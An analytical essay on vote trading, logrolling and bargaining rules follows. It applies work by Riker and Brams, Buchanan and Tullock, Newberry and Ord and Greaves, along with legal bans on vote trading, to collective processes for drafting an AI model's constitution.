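| A with B | 3, 3, −2x | 3, 3, −4 | 3, 3, −12 |
| A with B, B with C | 3 − 2x, 6, 3 − 2x | −1, 6, −1 | −9, 6, −9 |
| All three pairs | 6 − 2x each | 2, 2, 2 | −6, −6, −6 |

Each trade adds 3 to both partners' totals, whatever x is. Yet when x exceeds 3, all three blocs finish worse off than if nobody had traded. Each clause's effects on the three blocs add up to 5 − 2 − x, or 3 − x, so a clause does more good than harm only when x is below 3. The two partners have no reason to consider this when they trade, because the third bloc bears the loss of x.

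Riker and Brams discovered this paradox in 1973, using an example in which the trades defeat proposals instead of passing them. Three voters vote on six proposals. The numbers show what each voter gains or loses if a proposal passes, and a proposal that fails counts as zero.

| Proposal | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | +3 | +2 | −4 |
| Y | +3 | −4 | +2 |
| W | +2 | −4 | +3 |
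| Z | −4 | +2 | +3 |
| T | −4 | +3 | +2 |
| V | +2 | +3 | −4 |

Without trading, every proposal passes by two votes to one and each voter gets 2. The trades then run as follows:

1. Voter 2 gives voter 3 a vote on X and gets a vote on Y. Both proposals fail. Voters 2 and 3 rise to 4, and voter 1 falls to −4.
2. Voter 1 gives voter 2 a vote on W and gets a vote on Z. Both fail. Voter 1 recovers to −2 and voter 2 rises to 6, while voter 3 falls to −2.
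3. Voters 1 and 3 trade on T and V, which also fail. Everyone now has 0.

In every trade, each partner gave up a vote on a proposal worth 2 to them in order to defeat one that would have left them 4 worse off. No pair can improve on the final position, but each of the three voters had 2 before the trading began.

### Why no pair stops alone

When x is 6 and all three trades are in force, each bloc gets −6. If A and B cancel their deal, they each fall to −9 and C rises to +6. If A refuses to trade with anyone, B and C keep their deal and A gets −12. A therefore does better by trading, whatever the others do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off than if all had chosen differently. Unlike in the usual version, the temptation here is to make an agreement rather than break one.

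Buchanan and Tullock described a similar case in 1962, in which 100 farmers vote on repairs to local roads and share the cost of each repair. Only four or five farmers depend on each road, so every repair would fail if the farmers voted on each one separately and selfishly. If they trade votes, each farmer seeks the support of 50 others and ignores the cost to the remaining 49. The township ends up repairing its roads more than the farmers think worthwhile. A farmer who refuses to trade still pays for the other repairs but never gets his own road repaired.

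Buchanan and Tullock argue that farmers would not hold back even if they foresaw this, because whoever moves first still gains for a while, and general restraint would require every farmer to trust every other. But they think it may be in a farmer's long-run interest to support a change in the rules, since new rules would bind everyone.

An agreement among all the voters would not necessarily last either. In the Riker–Brams example, the three could trade back to the starting point and gain 2 each, but the deals that began the sequence would then be profitable again. Casella and Macé point out that after the first trade, voters 2 and 3 could instead trade with each other again, this time on W and V. Neither a pair of voters nor all three together could then find a trade that benefited everyone in it, so trading would stop, leaving voters 2 and 3 with 5 each and voter 1 with −8.

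Riker and Brams thought that occasional trading was probably beneficial and that systematic trading was the danger. In the bloc example, however, when x is 6, A and B gain 6 between them from a single trade and C loses 12. If few people trade, the partners may avoid the paradox, but someone outside the trade can still lose more than the partners gain.

Uslaner and Davis (1975), in an article also called *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found that only very restrictive conditions rule the paradox out. They extended the paradox to votes that require unanimity, though in that case the people who would have to make the trades that benefit everyone have no individual incentive to do so. The conditions give little indication of how often trading does harm in practice, which depends on people's actual preferences and is a question for models and experiments.

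### Why one voter cannot cheat the rule but two can

Voting clause by clause gives a single bloc no reason to lie if its preferences are separable, meaning that whether it wants a clause does not depend on which other clauses pass. A's vote on clause 1 affects only clause 1. If B and C agree on that clause, A's vote makes no difference. If they disagree, A decides the result, and an honest vote gives A what it wants. Whatever B and C do, A does at least as well by voting honestly as by lying, so the rule is strategyproof.

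Separability is a strong assumption for a constitution because the clauses interact. A person might want the model to give frank medical advice only if another clause makes it recommend seeing a doctor. They would have to guess whether the second clause will pass before voting on the first.

Majority voting belongs to a larger family of strategyproof rules. Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991), in *Voting by Committees*, consider rules that specify separately for each item which groups can get it adopted, provided that extra support never turns a win into a loss. For example, a clause about tone might need a simple majority, and a clause about dangerous information two thirds. They prove that, when preferences are separable, these are the only strategyproof rules under which every possible set of items could win. A designer who wants both properties therefore has to let people vote on each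 clause separately, which also gives them votes to trade.

A rule is pairwise strategyproof if no two participants can both gain by misreporting together. Clause-by-clause majority voting fails this test, as the first trade shows. A votes for clause 2 and B votes for clause 1, both against their true preferences, and both gain 3. Neither would gain by misreporting alone. If A voted for clause 2 and B didn't vote for clause 1 in return, A would lose 2.

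In *Pairwise Strategy-Proofness and Self-Enforcing Manipulation*, Serizawa (2005) argues for a weaker standard, which counts a joint lie against a rule only if neither partner has an incentive to betray the other. A and B's deal would not count, because each could get 5 by taking the other's vote and breaking its own promise. That incentive to betray offers some reassurance for a single secret ballot among strangers, but much less for an assembly whose members meet for months and vote in the open, since they can see who broke a promise and refuse to deal with them again.

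### How a package trades votes without a promise

If a drafter puts clauses 1 and 2 into a single measure, A and B no longer have to trust each other. Each gains 5 from one clause and loses 2 from the other, a net gain of 3 compared with neither passing, so both vote yes. C votes no and loses 2x, as it did after the explicit trade. The drafter has to know who wants what, but A and B don't even need to know that the other exists. The package would pass just as easily in a secret ballot of millions.

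Buchanan and Tullock described this kind of logrolling with political parties in mind. A voter may care so much about one issue that she backs the only party that shares her view on it, even if she opposes the rest of its programme. The same could happen when people choose between finished constitutions, as Frazier would have his citizens' council do. Members who chose a constitution for its clauses on children's safety would also be voting for whatever clauses it has on politics.

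The result can depend on which clauses the drafter combines. If all six go into one package, every bloc gets 6 − 2x if it passes and 0 if it fails. All three blocs accept the package when x is 2 and refuse it when x is 6, so the paradox disappears. But if the drafter pairs clauses 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6, each of the three packages passes by two blocs to one. When x is 6, every bloc again ends up at −6, even though no one made a promise or lied.

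A drafter with its own aims could add to the package of clauses 1 and 2 a third clause that leaves every bloc 1 worse off. A and B would still gain 2 each and vote yes, although no bloc would have traded a vote to get the extra clause. Casella and Macé also describe a model by Câmara and Eguia in which the drafter can split issues as well as combine them. Three issues are each worth +3 to a different voter and −2 to each of the other two. They fail whether people vote on them separately or as a single package, which would leave everyone 1 worse off.

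The drafter therefore splits each issue in half and pairs the halves. Combining half of the first issue with half of the second gives voters 1 and 2 a gain of 0.5 each, so the pair passes, and the other two pairs pass in the same way. All three issues have now passed in full, and every voter is worse off by 1. This works only if the issues divide neatly and the drafter knows everyone's preferences. Real clauses rarely divide so neatly, but a developer that surveys its stakeholders on each clause and then writes the text itself would have much of the information it needs to do this.

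## The case for permitting vote trading

Buchanan and Tullock knew that vote trading could leave their hundred farmers paying for more road repairs than they thought worthwhile, but still saw a reasonably strong ethical case for allowing some of it. When everyone has one vote on each issue, a person who strongly opposes a proposal has no more influence than a person who mildly favours it. If the opponent can offer the other person a vote on another issue in return for their vote on this one, both may end up better off.

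### What one vote each leaves out

In *The Structure of the Models*, another chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock imagine 100 voters, of whom 51 favour a measure and 49 oppose it. Each would accept the opposite result in return for $100. Passing the measure brings benefits of $5,100 and losses of $4,900, so majority rule produces the better result. If each opponent would instead need $200, the losses would be $9,800, but the measure would still pass.

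Trading gives the opponents a way to defeat the measure. They need to win over only two of the 51 supporters, and they can start with the least committed. *Simple Majority Voting* gives a political example from the early 1960s. A national referendum might have barred Southern Democrats from free radio time, because 51 per cent of voters could favour the ban without caring much about it. Congress would never have passed the ban, because the Southerners' allies would have promised votes on other measures to anyone who opposed it. The same reasoning applies to a vote on an AI model's constitution. A clause telling the model to answer with charts wherever possible might have mild support from most people and strong opposition from blind users, who could offer their votes on other clauses in exchange for votes against it.

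Buchanan and Tullock argue that vote trading need not undermine political equality, because giving people equal votes does not require assuming that they care equally about each issue.

The three-bloc example supports the argument most strongly when x is 2. If every pair trades, each bloc finishes with 2 instead of 0. Each bloc gets the two clauses it wants most, even though it is only a third of the electorate.

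Buchanan and Tullock also claim that trading changes a result only when the minority cares more than the majority, because strongly committed members of the majority can make counteroffers. This claim depends heavily on those counteroffers. When x is 6, C loses more from clause 1 than A gains, but A still wins if C fails to outbid it for B's vote. Their appeal to mutual benefit is also too broad. They count a change as an improvement if somebody gains and nobody loses. A trade between A and B alone doesn't meet that standard even when x is 2, because C loses 4.

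A defender can answer that C will benefit from later trades, or that A and B's combined gain of 6 outweighs C's loss. The first answer works only if C can find trading partners. The second requires comparing one group's gains with another's losses, and the gains are larger only in some trades. Casella and Macé conclude from the theoretical literature that vote trading is typically inefficient.

### Park's reply to Coleman

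Some early defenders of vote trading went further. Miller recounts that Tullock argued cyclical majorities disappear where logrolling is the norm, and that James Coleman suggested in 1966 that vote exchanges avoid Arrow's impossibility result. The idea has some appeal because Arrow's theorem covers only rankings, while trades also depend on how strongly voters care.

R. E. Park answered Coleman in the American Economic Review in 1967. Miller, in *Logrolling and The Arrow Paradox*, credits Park with reaching the same conclusion as his own short proof, which runs as follows for an odd number of voters with separable preferences and a series of yes-or-no issues:

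1. Call the package that gives the majority its way on every issue P. It wins if people vote honestly on each issue.
2. Suppose a majority could gain by agreeing on some other package, Q. Then a majority prefers Q to P.
3. Q must include the minority's choice on at least one issue. Switch that issue to the majority's choice, and a majority prefers the new package to Q.
4. The same step works against every package except P, and Q already beats P. Every package therefore loses to another, so the majorities form a cycle.

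Majority preferences over clauses 1 and 2 of the three-bloc example form such a cycle. A and B prefer passing both to passing neither. A and C prefer passing only clause 1 to passing both, since A keeps the clause it wants and C suffers one loss instead of two. B and C prefer passing neither to passing only clause 1. The vote on each clause has a clear result, and the cycle appears only when the voters compare packages.

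Miller concludes that logrolling cannot make cycles less frequent and may create them where the separate issues have none. His proof covers deals made by a majority of the voters. In his later article, he finds no such close connection between logrolling and cycles when a few people trade votes to tip a close vote. He also excludes Coleman's model from his framework, because Coleman treated vote exchange as an individual's choice under uncertainty.

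Park's reply does not refute the argument from intensity, but defenders of vote trading can no longer claim that trading will settle on one outcome. In a constitution exercise, the result could depend on which deal was in force when the organisers closed the ballot.

### A parliament of moral theories

Another defence of bargaining comes from moral philosophy. In 2006, Nick Bostrom suggested a way for a single person to act when unsure which moral theory is right, and he developed it with Toby Ord. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) sets it out at length. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. The delegates negotiate and vote, and she does what they decide.

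Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of the 100 delegates in her parliament, 40 care only about human welfare and favour the pie, which she would enjoy most. Another 30 count the welfare of pigs but not clams, and favour the linguine. Ten count the welfare of all animals and favour the curry. The last 20 forbid pork and accept either alternative. If Kira followed the theory she finds most likely, she would eat the pie, although she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that eating it is wrong. If she chose the meal most likely to be permissible, she would have the linguine, which has a 50 per cent chance. They expect the parliament to choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

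The main rival approach scores each option under each theory and averages the scores, weighted by credence. This requires a common scale for theories that may have nothing in common, and a theory that assigns enormous stakes can dominate the average even if Kira thinks it is almost certainly false. In the parliament, a theory's power depends only on its number of delegates. Delegates can concentrate their bargaining on the decisions that matter most under their theory, but they gain nothing by calling every decision vital.

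This feature carries over well to real stakeholders. A group could not increase its influence by exaggerating all its concerns, and nobody would have to measure one group's distress against another's. The case for settling several issues together also carries over. Newberry and Ord point out that a parliament that decides issues one at a time can make a series of choices that every theory considers worse than another available series. The six clauses are such a case when x is 2. A single decision about everything would avoid the problem, but Newberry and Ord think it would be intractably complex. Trading votes between motions is a compromise between deciding each issue separately and deciding everything at once.

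Other parts of the model do not carry over to real stakeholders. Kira's credences determine how many delegates each theory gets, but someone has to decide which people count as stakeholders and whether those most affected deserve extra seats. A philosopher can also stipulate what imaginary delegates know and how they behave, which no one can do for real people. And a theory can lose a vote without anyone being worse off, while a group that loses may have to live with an AI system that serves it badly.

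Newberry and Ord also acknowledge that real parliaments differ in almost every respect, and that specifying the imaginary one completely may be about as hard as solving the problem of ideal government. Moral philosophers were hoping to take that solution from politics, so a collective alignment process can't get it from them.

### Proportional chances voting

Newberry and Ord tentatively recommend proportional chances voting, in which each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before voting, delegates may trade votes between motions, propose new options or agree to back a compromise. A lottery then decides each motion, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. The method resembles a random dictatorship, but Newberry and Ord reject that name because the delegate whose vote is drawn may have agreed to vote for a compromise.

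If A and B trade votes, clauses 1 and 2 are certain to pass under majority rule, but each has only a two-thirds probability of passing under proportional chances. The table shows what each bloc can expect on average from the two clauses.

| Rule and behaviour | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule, no trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority rule, A trades with B | 3 | 3 | −2x |
| Proportional chances, no trade | 1 | 1 | −2x/3 |
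| Proportional chances, A trades with B | 2 | 2 | −4x/3 |

A and B now gain only 1 each from the trade, and C loses a third as much as before. But C starts out worse off, because each clause has a one-third chance of passing even when only one bloc votes for it.

The rule also changes each side's bargaining power. Once A and B have a deal under majority rule, they don't need C's votes on these clauses, whereas under proportional chances C's votes always control a third of the chance on every clause. Suppose milder versions of both clauses would together be worth 2.5 to A, 2.5 to B and 0 to C. Under majority rule, A and B would refuse them, since their deal gives them 3 each. Under proportional chances that deal is worth only 2 each, so all three blocs gain by agreeing to vote for the milder versions, provided they keep their word.

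Newberry and Ord want this incentive, which gives even a large majority reason to make concessions to a small minority. It works less obviously in Kira's case. Lentil curry is the worst of the three meals for the 40 delegates who care only about human welfare, so they would do better with any lottery that included the other two. To win them over, the other delegates would probably need to offer them something on a different motion. Newberry and Ord concede that the example has too little structure for a formal verdict.

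A lottery will sometimes pick an option that almost everyone rejects. To prevent this, Newberry and Ord have the delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. They admit that members of a real parliament would notice the deception, at least over time. Once real stakeholders noticed, A and B would know that two of the three blocs were enough to win, and they would have no more reason to compromise than under majority rule.

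The organisers of a real process would therefore have to run the lottery and abide by it. They could limit the damage by screening out dangerous options first, although whoever did the screening would gain much of the power the lottery was supposed to spread. Many people might accept a one-in-three chance of losing to a minority on a clause about a model's tone, but it is hard to imagine them accepting it on a clause about help with weapons.

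### Moral trade and the Nash bargain

Ord's 2015 article *Moral Trade* also considers bargains between real people with different moral views. In one example, one person cares most about animals and another about global poverty. The second gives up meat if the first donates to a poverty charity, and each thinks the exchange has made the world better. Ord notes that each must trust the other to keep the bargain and believe that the other would not have done the same thing anyway.

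A participant who votes for a clause she thinks is mistaken may still be serving her values, if the clause she wins in return matters more. This answers a natural worry about vote trading, since many disagreements about AI behaviour are moral and trading votes on them can seem like a betrayal of one's values. The argument won't persuade someone who thinks that voting for a wrong is itself wrong, whatever the consequences. People with such absolute commitments can make few trades, so a process that relies on trading may leave them with less influence than more flexible participants.

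Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt replace the voting with a formula from bargaining theory. As Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, explains, the asymmetric Nash bargaining solution chooses the option x that maximises

(u₁(x) − u₁(d))^a₁ × (u₂(x) − u₂(d))^a₂ × … × (uₙ(x) − uₙ(d))^aₙ

Here uᵢ(x) is the value of x according to theory i, and aᵢ is the person's credence in that theory. The fallback, d, is what happens if the bargainers fail to agree. The formula applies only to options, including lotteries, that are at least as good as the fallback according to every theory. If the bargainers are stakeholder groups instead of theories, aᵢ could be each group's share of the population. Multiplying all of one theory's values by ten would not change the choice, so the theories' values don't need to be on a common scale.

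In one of Greaves's examples, a person is equally inclined towards utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to local people in need or to efforts to reduce existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). The first number in each cell is the utilitarian value and the second is the common-sense value.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
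|---|---|---|
| Give to reduce existential risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Give to local people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

Greaves's fallback is a lottery in which the option each theory ranks highest has a chance equal to the credence in that theory. Here it is a coin toss between the top left and bottom right cells, with an average value of 0 under each theory. The formula selects the top right cell, which follows common-sense morality on killing and utilitarianism on the donation, as might happen if two voters traded votes.

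With only one issue to decide, the formula's result does not depend on how strongly each theory prefers its option. If someone has 90 per cent credence that eating meat is slightly better than abstaining and 10 per cent that it is seriously wrong, no option improves on the fallback for both theories. The formula then prescribes eating meat with a probability of 90 per cent, however serious the possible wrong. Vote trading has the same limitation because a trade requires a second issue.

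The choice of fallback can matter more than the bargaining. If the formula is applied only to clauses 1 and 2, and the fallback is that neither passes, the formula selects that fallback because every alternative makes C worse off. If the fallback is a lottery among the three blocs' favourite packages, the formula again selects the fallback, and each clause has a one-third chance of passing. If the fallback is A and B's deal, both clauses pass.

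Bargaining over all six clauses gives the blocs more to trade, but the outcome still depends on the fallback. If x is 2 and the fallback is that nothing passes, then under the formula all six clauses pass and each bloc gets 2. If A and B can instead carry out their deal without C, the fallback is 3 for A, 3 for B and −4 for C. The four clauses that A and B want then pass, and each of C's two clauses has about a 52 per cent chance of passing. On average, A and B get about 3.9 each and C gets −2.8. In today's consultations, the developer writes the rules itself if the public can't agree. That fallback favours groups that already like the developer's draft, since they lose little if talks fail.

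Greaves thinks the formula looks, if anything, slightly worse than averaging as a way to handle moral uncertainty, partly because its verdicts depend on which options one includes. The formula also breaks down if the person gives any credence to a theory that values all outcomes equally. That theory can never gain anything over the fallback, so the product is zero for every option. In a real consultation, a group with no opinion would have the same effect, and the organisers would have to leave it out of the calculation.

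### Threats and unequal bargaining power

Allowing vote trading also gives people a reason to threaten one another. For example, a clause might be worth 5 to A, 1 to B and −1 to C, and would pass if everyone voted honestly. B threatens to vote against it unless A supports a second clause, worth 3 to B and −2 to A, which would otherwise fail. If A gives in, A ends up with 3 instead of 5, and B gets 4 instead of 1. If A refuses and B carries out the threat, A loses 5 and B loses only 1.

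B would harm itself by carrying out the threat, so A can refuse and hope that B is bluffing. Refusing is reasonable in a single vote between strangers, but in an assembly that meets for months, B may accept the loss of 1 to build a reputation for carrying out threats. Under proportional chances voting, each threat is weaker, but everyone can make one because every vote affects the odds. A bloc could even propose an option that everyone dislikes and threaten to vote for it.

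Greaves's fallback is a better defence against threats because it depends on what each theory considers best. A theory gains nothing by threatening to do something worse. A philosopher can stipulate that imaginary delegates report their favourites truthfully, but real stakeholders would have to report their own. A group could name an extreme package as its favourite to make the fallback worse for everyone else, and no rule based only on self-reports could entirely prevent this.

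A separate worry is that vote trading favours skilled bargainers. Buchanan and Tullock concede that the most effective bargainer among the farmers in their example would have a considerable advantage. Groups with experienced negotiators and time to spare would probably also get better terms on an AI constitution, even if every participant had the same number of votes. Organisers could give each group a trained representative, publish the terms of every deal, or have a neutral broker suggest trades. These measures would help groups that are already organised enough to say what they want, but people who share an interest and have never met would still need someone to bring them together.

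Defenders can also point out that negotiating skill matters under any rule. *The Structure of the Models* suggests that the more important political trades probably happen out of public view, as compromises nobody calls logrolling. A developer that bars participants from trading votes may still bargain over the final text with its own staff, customers and regulators, without involving ordinary participants. This is a good argument for making deals public, but it supports wider trading only if open deals would replace some of the private ones.

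### Deep democracy

In August 2025, Tyler John's *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* extended the ideal behind these proposals to advanced AI. John addresses people who will not align artificial general intelligence (AGI) to their own values, either because others will build it or because they think imposing their values would be wrong. As a next-best option, he proposes aligning it to a process that is "arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function". Such a process would account for everything a person values and how much, which a yes-or-no vote cannot do. John cites bargaining theory and quadratic voting, a rule that charges people more for each additional vote on an issue, as attempts to capture this ideal.

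John argues that deep democracy would prevent both a dictator and a bare majority from deciding the future alone, so even very unusual values would have some place in it. He compares it to a real-life moral parliament that hedges against one mistaken moral theory controlling everything. He also considers the possibility that a few kinds of outcome are astronomically more valuable than the rest. If so, a future that includes something of what everyone values has a good chance of including at least some of those outcomes.

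Critics object that the proposal states a goal but doesn't specify a system. Nearly everyone would like a process that responds deeply to each person's values, but any actual process must choose among those values when they conflict. One hard case is a small group that believes an issue has astronomically high stakes. If the process gives the group extra weight for that belief, it risks the fanaticism that the moral parliament was meant to avoid. If it gives everyone the same total influence, as the parliament does, the group can win on that issue only by conceding others, and even that may not be enough.

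Some critics also doubt that an AI developer faces the choice John describes. Companies adapt their models to many uses, and the models mostly carry out particular tasks for particular users rather than pursue a plan for humanity. On this view, the greater danger is that one AI system gains control over everyone, and choosing its values democratically would not make that control legitimate. People could instead keep more power over their own lives and trade directly with one another, as they do in markets. But markets give richer people more influence, so this alternative would need a large redistribution of wealth to give the poor a comparable say.

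## The case for barring vote trading, and the rules that do it

People who trade votes normally expect to gain, but the main argument for barring the practice is that it can harm others. When A and B trade in the three-bloc example, C loses. A and B have no reason to find out how much, because C's loss doesn't affect what either of them gets.

Riker and Brams point to American tariff policy, which the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider studied in 1935. He thought the aim was to protect a few industries judged to deserve it, but Congress protected industries so indiscriminately that the policy no longer made sense. Riker and Brams wanted to explain failures like this. They also report that Coleman, the early defender of vote exchange, later found it profitable only under "absolutely free and frictionless political exchange".

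Defenders hope that C will find partners of its own, but the other two may do better without it.

### Why a coalition leaves people out

In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), Riker concluded that participants form coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger" (quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle*). He derived this for zero-sum games, in which one side's gains equal the other side's losses, and assumed that the players are rational, have perfect information and can pay one another for support.

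Suppose there are five equal blocs, and a coalition can take 1 unit from each bloc it leaves out. A coalition of three takes 2 units, or about 0.67 per member. If it admits a fourth bloc, it takes only 1 unit, or 0.25 per member, and if it admits all five, it takes nothing. With n blocs and a coalition of k, each member gets (n − k)/k, which falls with every new member.

Vote trades are not usually zero-sum, but some of the same reasoning applies. When x is 2, A and B each get 3 if they trade only with each other, but 2 if all three pairs trade. So they have a reason to exclude C even when wider trading would benefit everyone. But they would have to hold each other to that agreement, because B could gain still more from a second deal with C. Organised groups will probably find it easier than individuals to enforce such agreements.

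Riker's wording also allows for some caution. A coalition that fears defections will recruit spare members, and one that needs two thirds of the votes will have to recruit more members than one that needs a simple majority, but neither has a reason to include everybody.

Vote trading is more likely to leave out some groups than others. If a clause is ten votes short in a body of 100, its supporters will approach a group of 12 before a group of 3. A very small group can be a valuable partner when the vote is close, but it can't rely on that. To trade, a group also needs votes it is willing to give away. People with several disabilities might care a great deal about almost every clause on how a model communicates, and so have little to offer in exchange. People who are affected by the system but have no seat in the process have nothing to offer.

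This weakens the claim that trading protects minorities. Trading protects a minority that cares intensely about a few issues, is indifferent to others and has enough votes to affect outcomes. A minority without these advantages may do worse than under simple majority voting, because other people's deals harm it.

### What traded votes conceal

After A and B trade, clause 2 passes by two blocs to one. Anyone who reads the result will think that most stakeholders want the model to give a source for every factual claim, even though two of the three blocs oppose it. This may not matter much in a legislature, because a law takes effect whatever its supporters privately thought of it.

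In a collective alignment process, a developer could also use the votes as data to guess what people would want in cases that no clause covers, or to train a reward model. If enough participants in the 2023 constitution exercise had traded votes, the software could have put people with opposite views in the same opinion group, which would have changed the ranking of statements.

Vote trading also undermines one reason for consulting a varied group, which is that its members notice different things. If a participant has traded away her vote on whether an answer is accurate, the tally counts her partner's judgement twice and leaves hers out.

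A defender of vote trading can answer that trades reveal which issues people care about most, which an honest vote doesn't. But a tally doesn't show who traded what, so the organisers would need a record of the deals, and participants would have to be willing to disclose them.

### How far the theory supports a ban

These arguments show how trading can do harm, but not how often it does. Ferejohn (1974), in *Sour Notes on the Theory of Vote Trading*, complained that the literature had many intuitive arguments and carefully constructed examples but few general theorems. Writers disagreed so much about concepts and definitions that they seemed to reach quite different conclusions about what trading does in legislatures.

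His complaint applies to both sides. The three-bloc example can support a ban or oppose one, depending on the value of x. Casella and Palfrey (2018) have since filled part of the gap by proving that a finite series of trades can always reach a stable allocation of votes, though a stable outcome need not be the one a majority prefers. Their proof helps somewhat in predicting the results of trading, but it doesn't guarantee that they will be good.

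Opponents can still argue that people harmed by trades they took no part in never agreed to the risk. This is a reasonable ground for limiting trades, but whether it justifies a particular limit depends on which trades that limit stops.

### Bans on trading among legislators

The most direct limit is to prohibit the agreement itself. Colorado's constitution does this in Article V, section 40. A legislator who offers to vote a certain way on one measure in return for another legislator's vote on a different one commits "solicitation of bribery", according to LegiSource's *Bribery and influence in general assembly* (2012). A legislator who carries out such an exchange commits bribery. The legislature must expel the offender, who can never return to it, and a court may impose further punishment, according to FindLaw's *Bribery and influence in general assembly*. North Dakota's constitution has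 a clause in almost the same words.

The Colorado rule remains in force. *Ethics Laws and Rules for Members of the General Assembly*, a memorandum that the Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services last reviewed in October 2025, explains that "bribery" in this rule is the constitution's term for vote trading. A state House ethics committee can hear complaints that a member broke the rule.

The same memorandum describes a large gap that lets legislators make agreements with non-legislators, such as lobbyists, to support or oppose different measures. Two legislators who cannot lawfully bargain with each other could apparently each make an agreement with the same lobbyist. Because the rule covers exchanges between separate measures, it also does not obviously prevent two members from putting what each wants into a single bill.

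Even a rule without these gaps would be hard to enforce, because someone has to prove there was an agreement. Two legislators who regularly support each other's bills may have made a deal, may have an unspoken understanding, or may simply like each other's bills. A strict ban could therefore discourage cautious members from ordinary compromise while doing little to stop experienced members from trading votes.

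### Vote swaps between citizens

American courts have been more tolerant of trades between ordinary voters. Before the 2000 presidential election, two websites invited minor-party supporters in closely contested states to swap votes with major-party supporters in safe states. The main aim was to help Al Gore win while still getting Ralph Nader, the Green candidate, the 5 per cent of the national vote his party needed to receive federal funding. One of the sites matched 5,041 people. California's secretary of state threatened its owners with prosecution, and both sites disabled their matching systems.

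In *Porter v. Bowen*, the federal appeals court for the western states decided in 2007 that this threat had violated the First Amendment right to free speech. Judge Fisher (2007) reasoned that someone who sells a vote makes a private profit, whereas someone who swaps votes gets only a slightly better chance of the election result she wants. The state had a legitimate interest in preventing fraud, since people could lie about where they lived or promise the same vote several times. But there was no evidence that anyone had done so, and California had not shown that it needed to disable the systems altogether. The ruling protects honest swaps that involve no money.

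The court declined to rehear *Porter v. Jones* in 2008, and three judges dissented. Kleinfeld (2008) argued that a promise is a thing of value, as it is in contract law, so both people in a vote swap are buying and selling. He also objected that swaps allowed voters in a large, safe state to flood smaller states with votes that residents there would not otherwise have cast. This second objection concerns harm to people outside the swap, such as a supporter of George W. Bush in a contested state whose candidate could lose because of it.

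The majority is more persuasive about money, since a swap gives the rich no extra influence. Kleinfeld's second objection is harder to dismiss, because keeping money out of a swap does not protect the people outside the deal.

### The sale of shareholders' votes

Company law restricts vote trading only in part. Anyone who buys ordinary shares usually gets votes with them, and this is generally accepted because the buyer also takes on the risk of a bad decision. The problem arises when shareholders sell their votes but keep their shares, because the buyer can then help control the company without bearing much of the loss if it does badly.

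In *Schreiber v. Carney* (1982), a court in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, held that a deal of this kind is not automatically illegal. Such a deal is illegal if its purpose is to defraud other shareholders or deprive them of their say. Otherwise, a court can examine whether it is fair. Independent shareholders had approved the deal in this case after full disclosure, which counted in its favour.

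Each of these rules suggests a way to treat vote trades in AI alignment, though none was written for that purpose. Colorado's rule applies to people who vote on behalf of others, and the federal decision applies to people who vote on their own behalf. A process could similarly set stricter rules for delegates in an assembly than for participants in a survey. Only the Delaware approach depends directly on how a deal affects people outside it. To use it, a process would need someone with the authority to review deals and enough information to judge them.

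The First Amendment restricts governments, so it would not prevent a private AI company from banning vote swaps in its own consultation. A US public body running a similar consultation would have less freedom to ban them.

### The secret ballot

Organisers can make trades harder to carry out instead of prohibiting them. Under a secret ballot, neither partner can check whether the other voted as promised. The vote-swapping sites of 2000 had this problem. One told its users that they had only a "friendly agreement" and were taking each other's word. Nobody knows how many of the 5,041 people voted as they had promised.

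Secret voting works only if participants can't infer each other's votes, and in a small group they often can. If the three blocs vote secretly on clause 2 and it passes by two to one, B can work out that A kept its promise, because C had no reason to support the clause. In a body of 1,000 people, B could learn almost nothing about any one person's vote from the result. Participants who trust each other can also trade without checking, which favours friends and members of the same organisation over strangers.

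The main drawback of a secret ballot is that people can't hold the delegates who represent them accountable, because they can't find out how those delegates voted. Secrecy therefore suits a large survey, where participants speak only for themselves, much better than an elected assembly. It also doesn't stop a drafter from combining unrelated clauses in a package.

### Single-subject rules and votes on each clause

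Many American state constitutions require each bill to deal with a single subject, a rule meant to prevent such packages. An AI constitution could have a similar rule, or its organisers could go further and hold a separate vote on every clause.

Jones, Chervenak and Christakis (2023), in *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas*, show how far a package can depart from what majorities want on the individual issues in it. In one example, five voters consider a package of three issues, and each voter gains or loses 1 on each issue if the package passes.

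| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Whole package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

The package passes by three votes to two, although three of the five voters oppose issue 2 and three oppose issue 3. The group gains 1 in total. If the voters had decided each issue separately, only issue 1 would have passed and the group would have gained 3.

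Jones and colleagues construct a more extreme case, in which seven voters unanimously reject a package of nine issues even though seven of the issues each have majority support. Splitting a package does not necessarily help. In another example, 13 voters face 21 issues, split into a package of the 11 that have majority support and a package of the ten that don't. The popular package fails with only two votes in favour, and the unpopular one passes with only three against.

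These examples are contrived, and an ordinary package does slightly more good than harm. Jones and colleagues score a decision by adding up everyone's gains and losses, with the signs reversed if the package fails, and dividing by the number of voters times the number of issues. The result lies between −1 and 1. If each voter is equally likely to gain or lose from each issue, a package of m issues put to n voters has an expected score of about

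2 / (π√(nm))

With 101 voters and 101 issues, the package's expected score is about 0.006, while separate votes on the same issues would average about 0.08. Splitting the package at random into k smaller ones multiplies the expected score by roughly √k, as long as the parts stay fairly large. Four packages would therefore score about twice as high as one.

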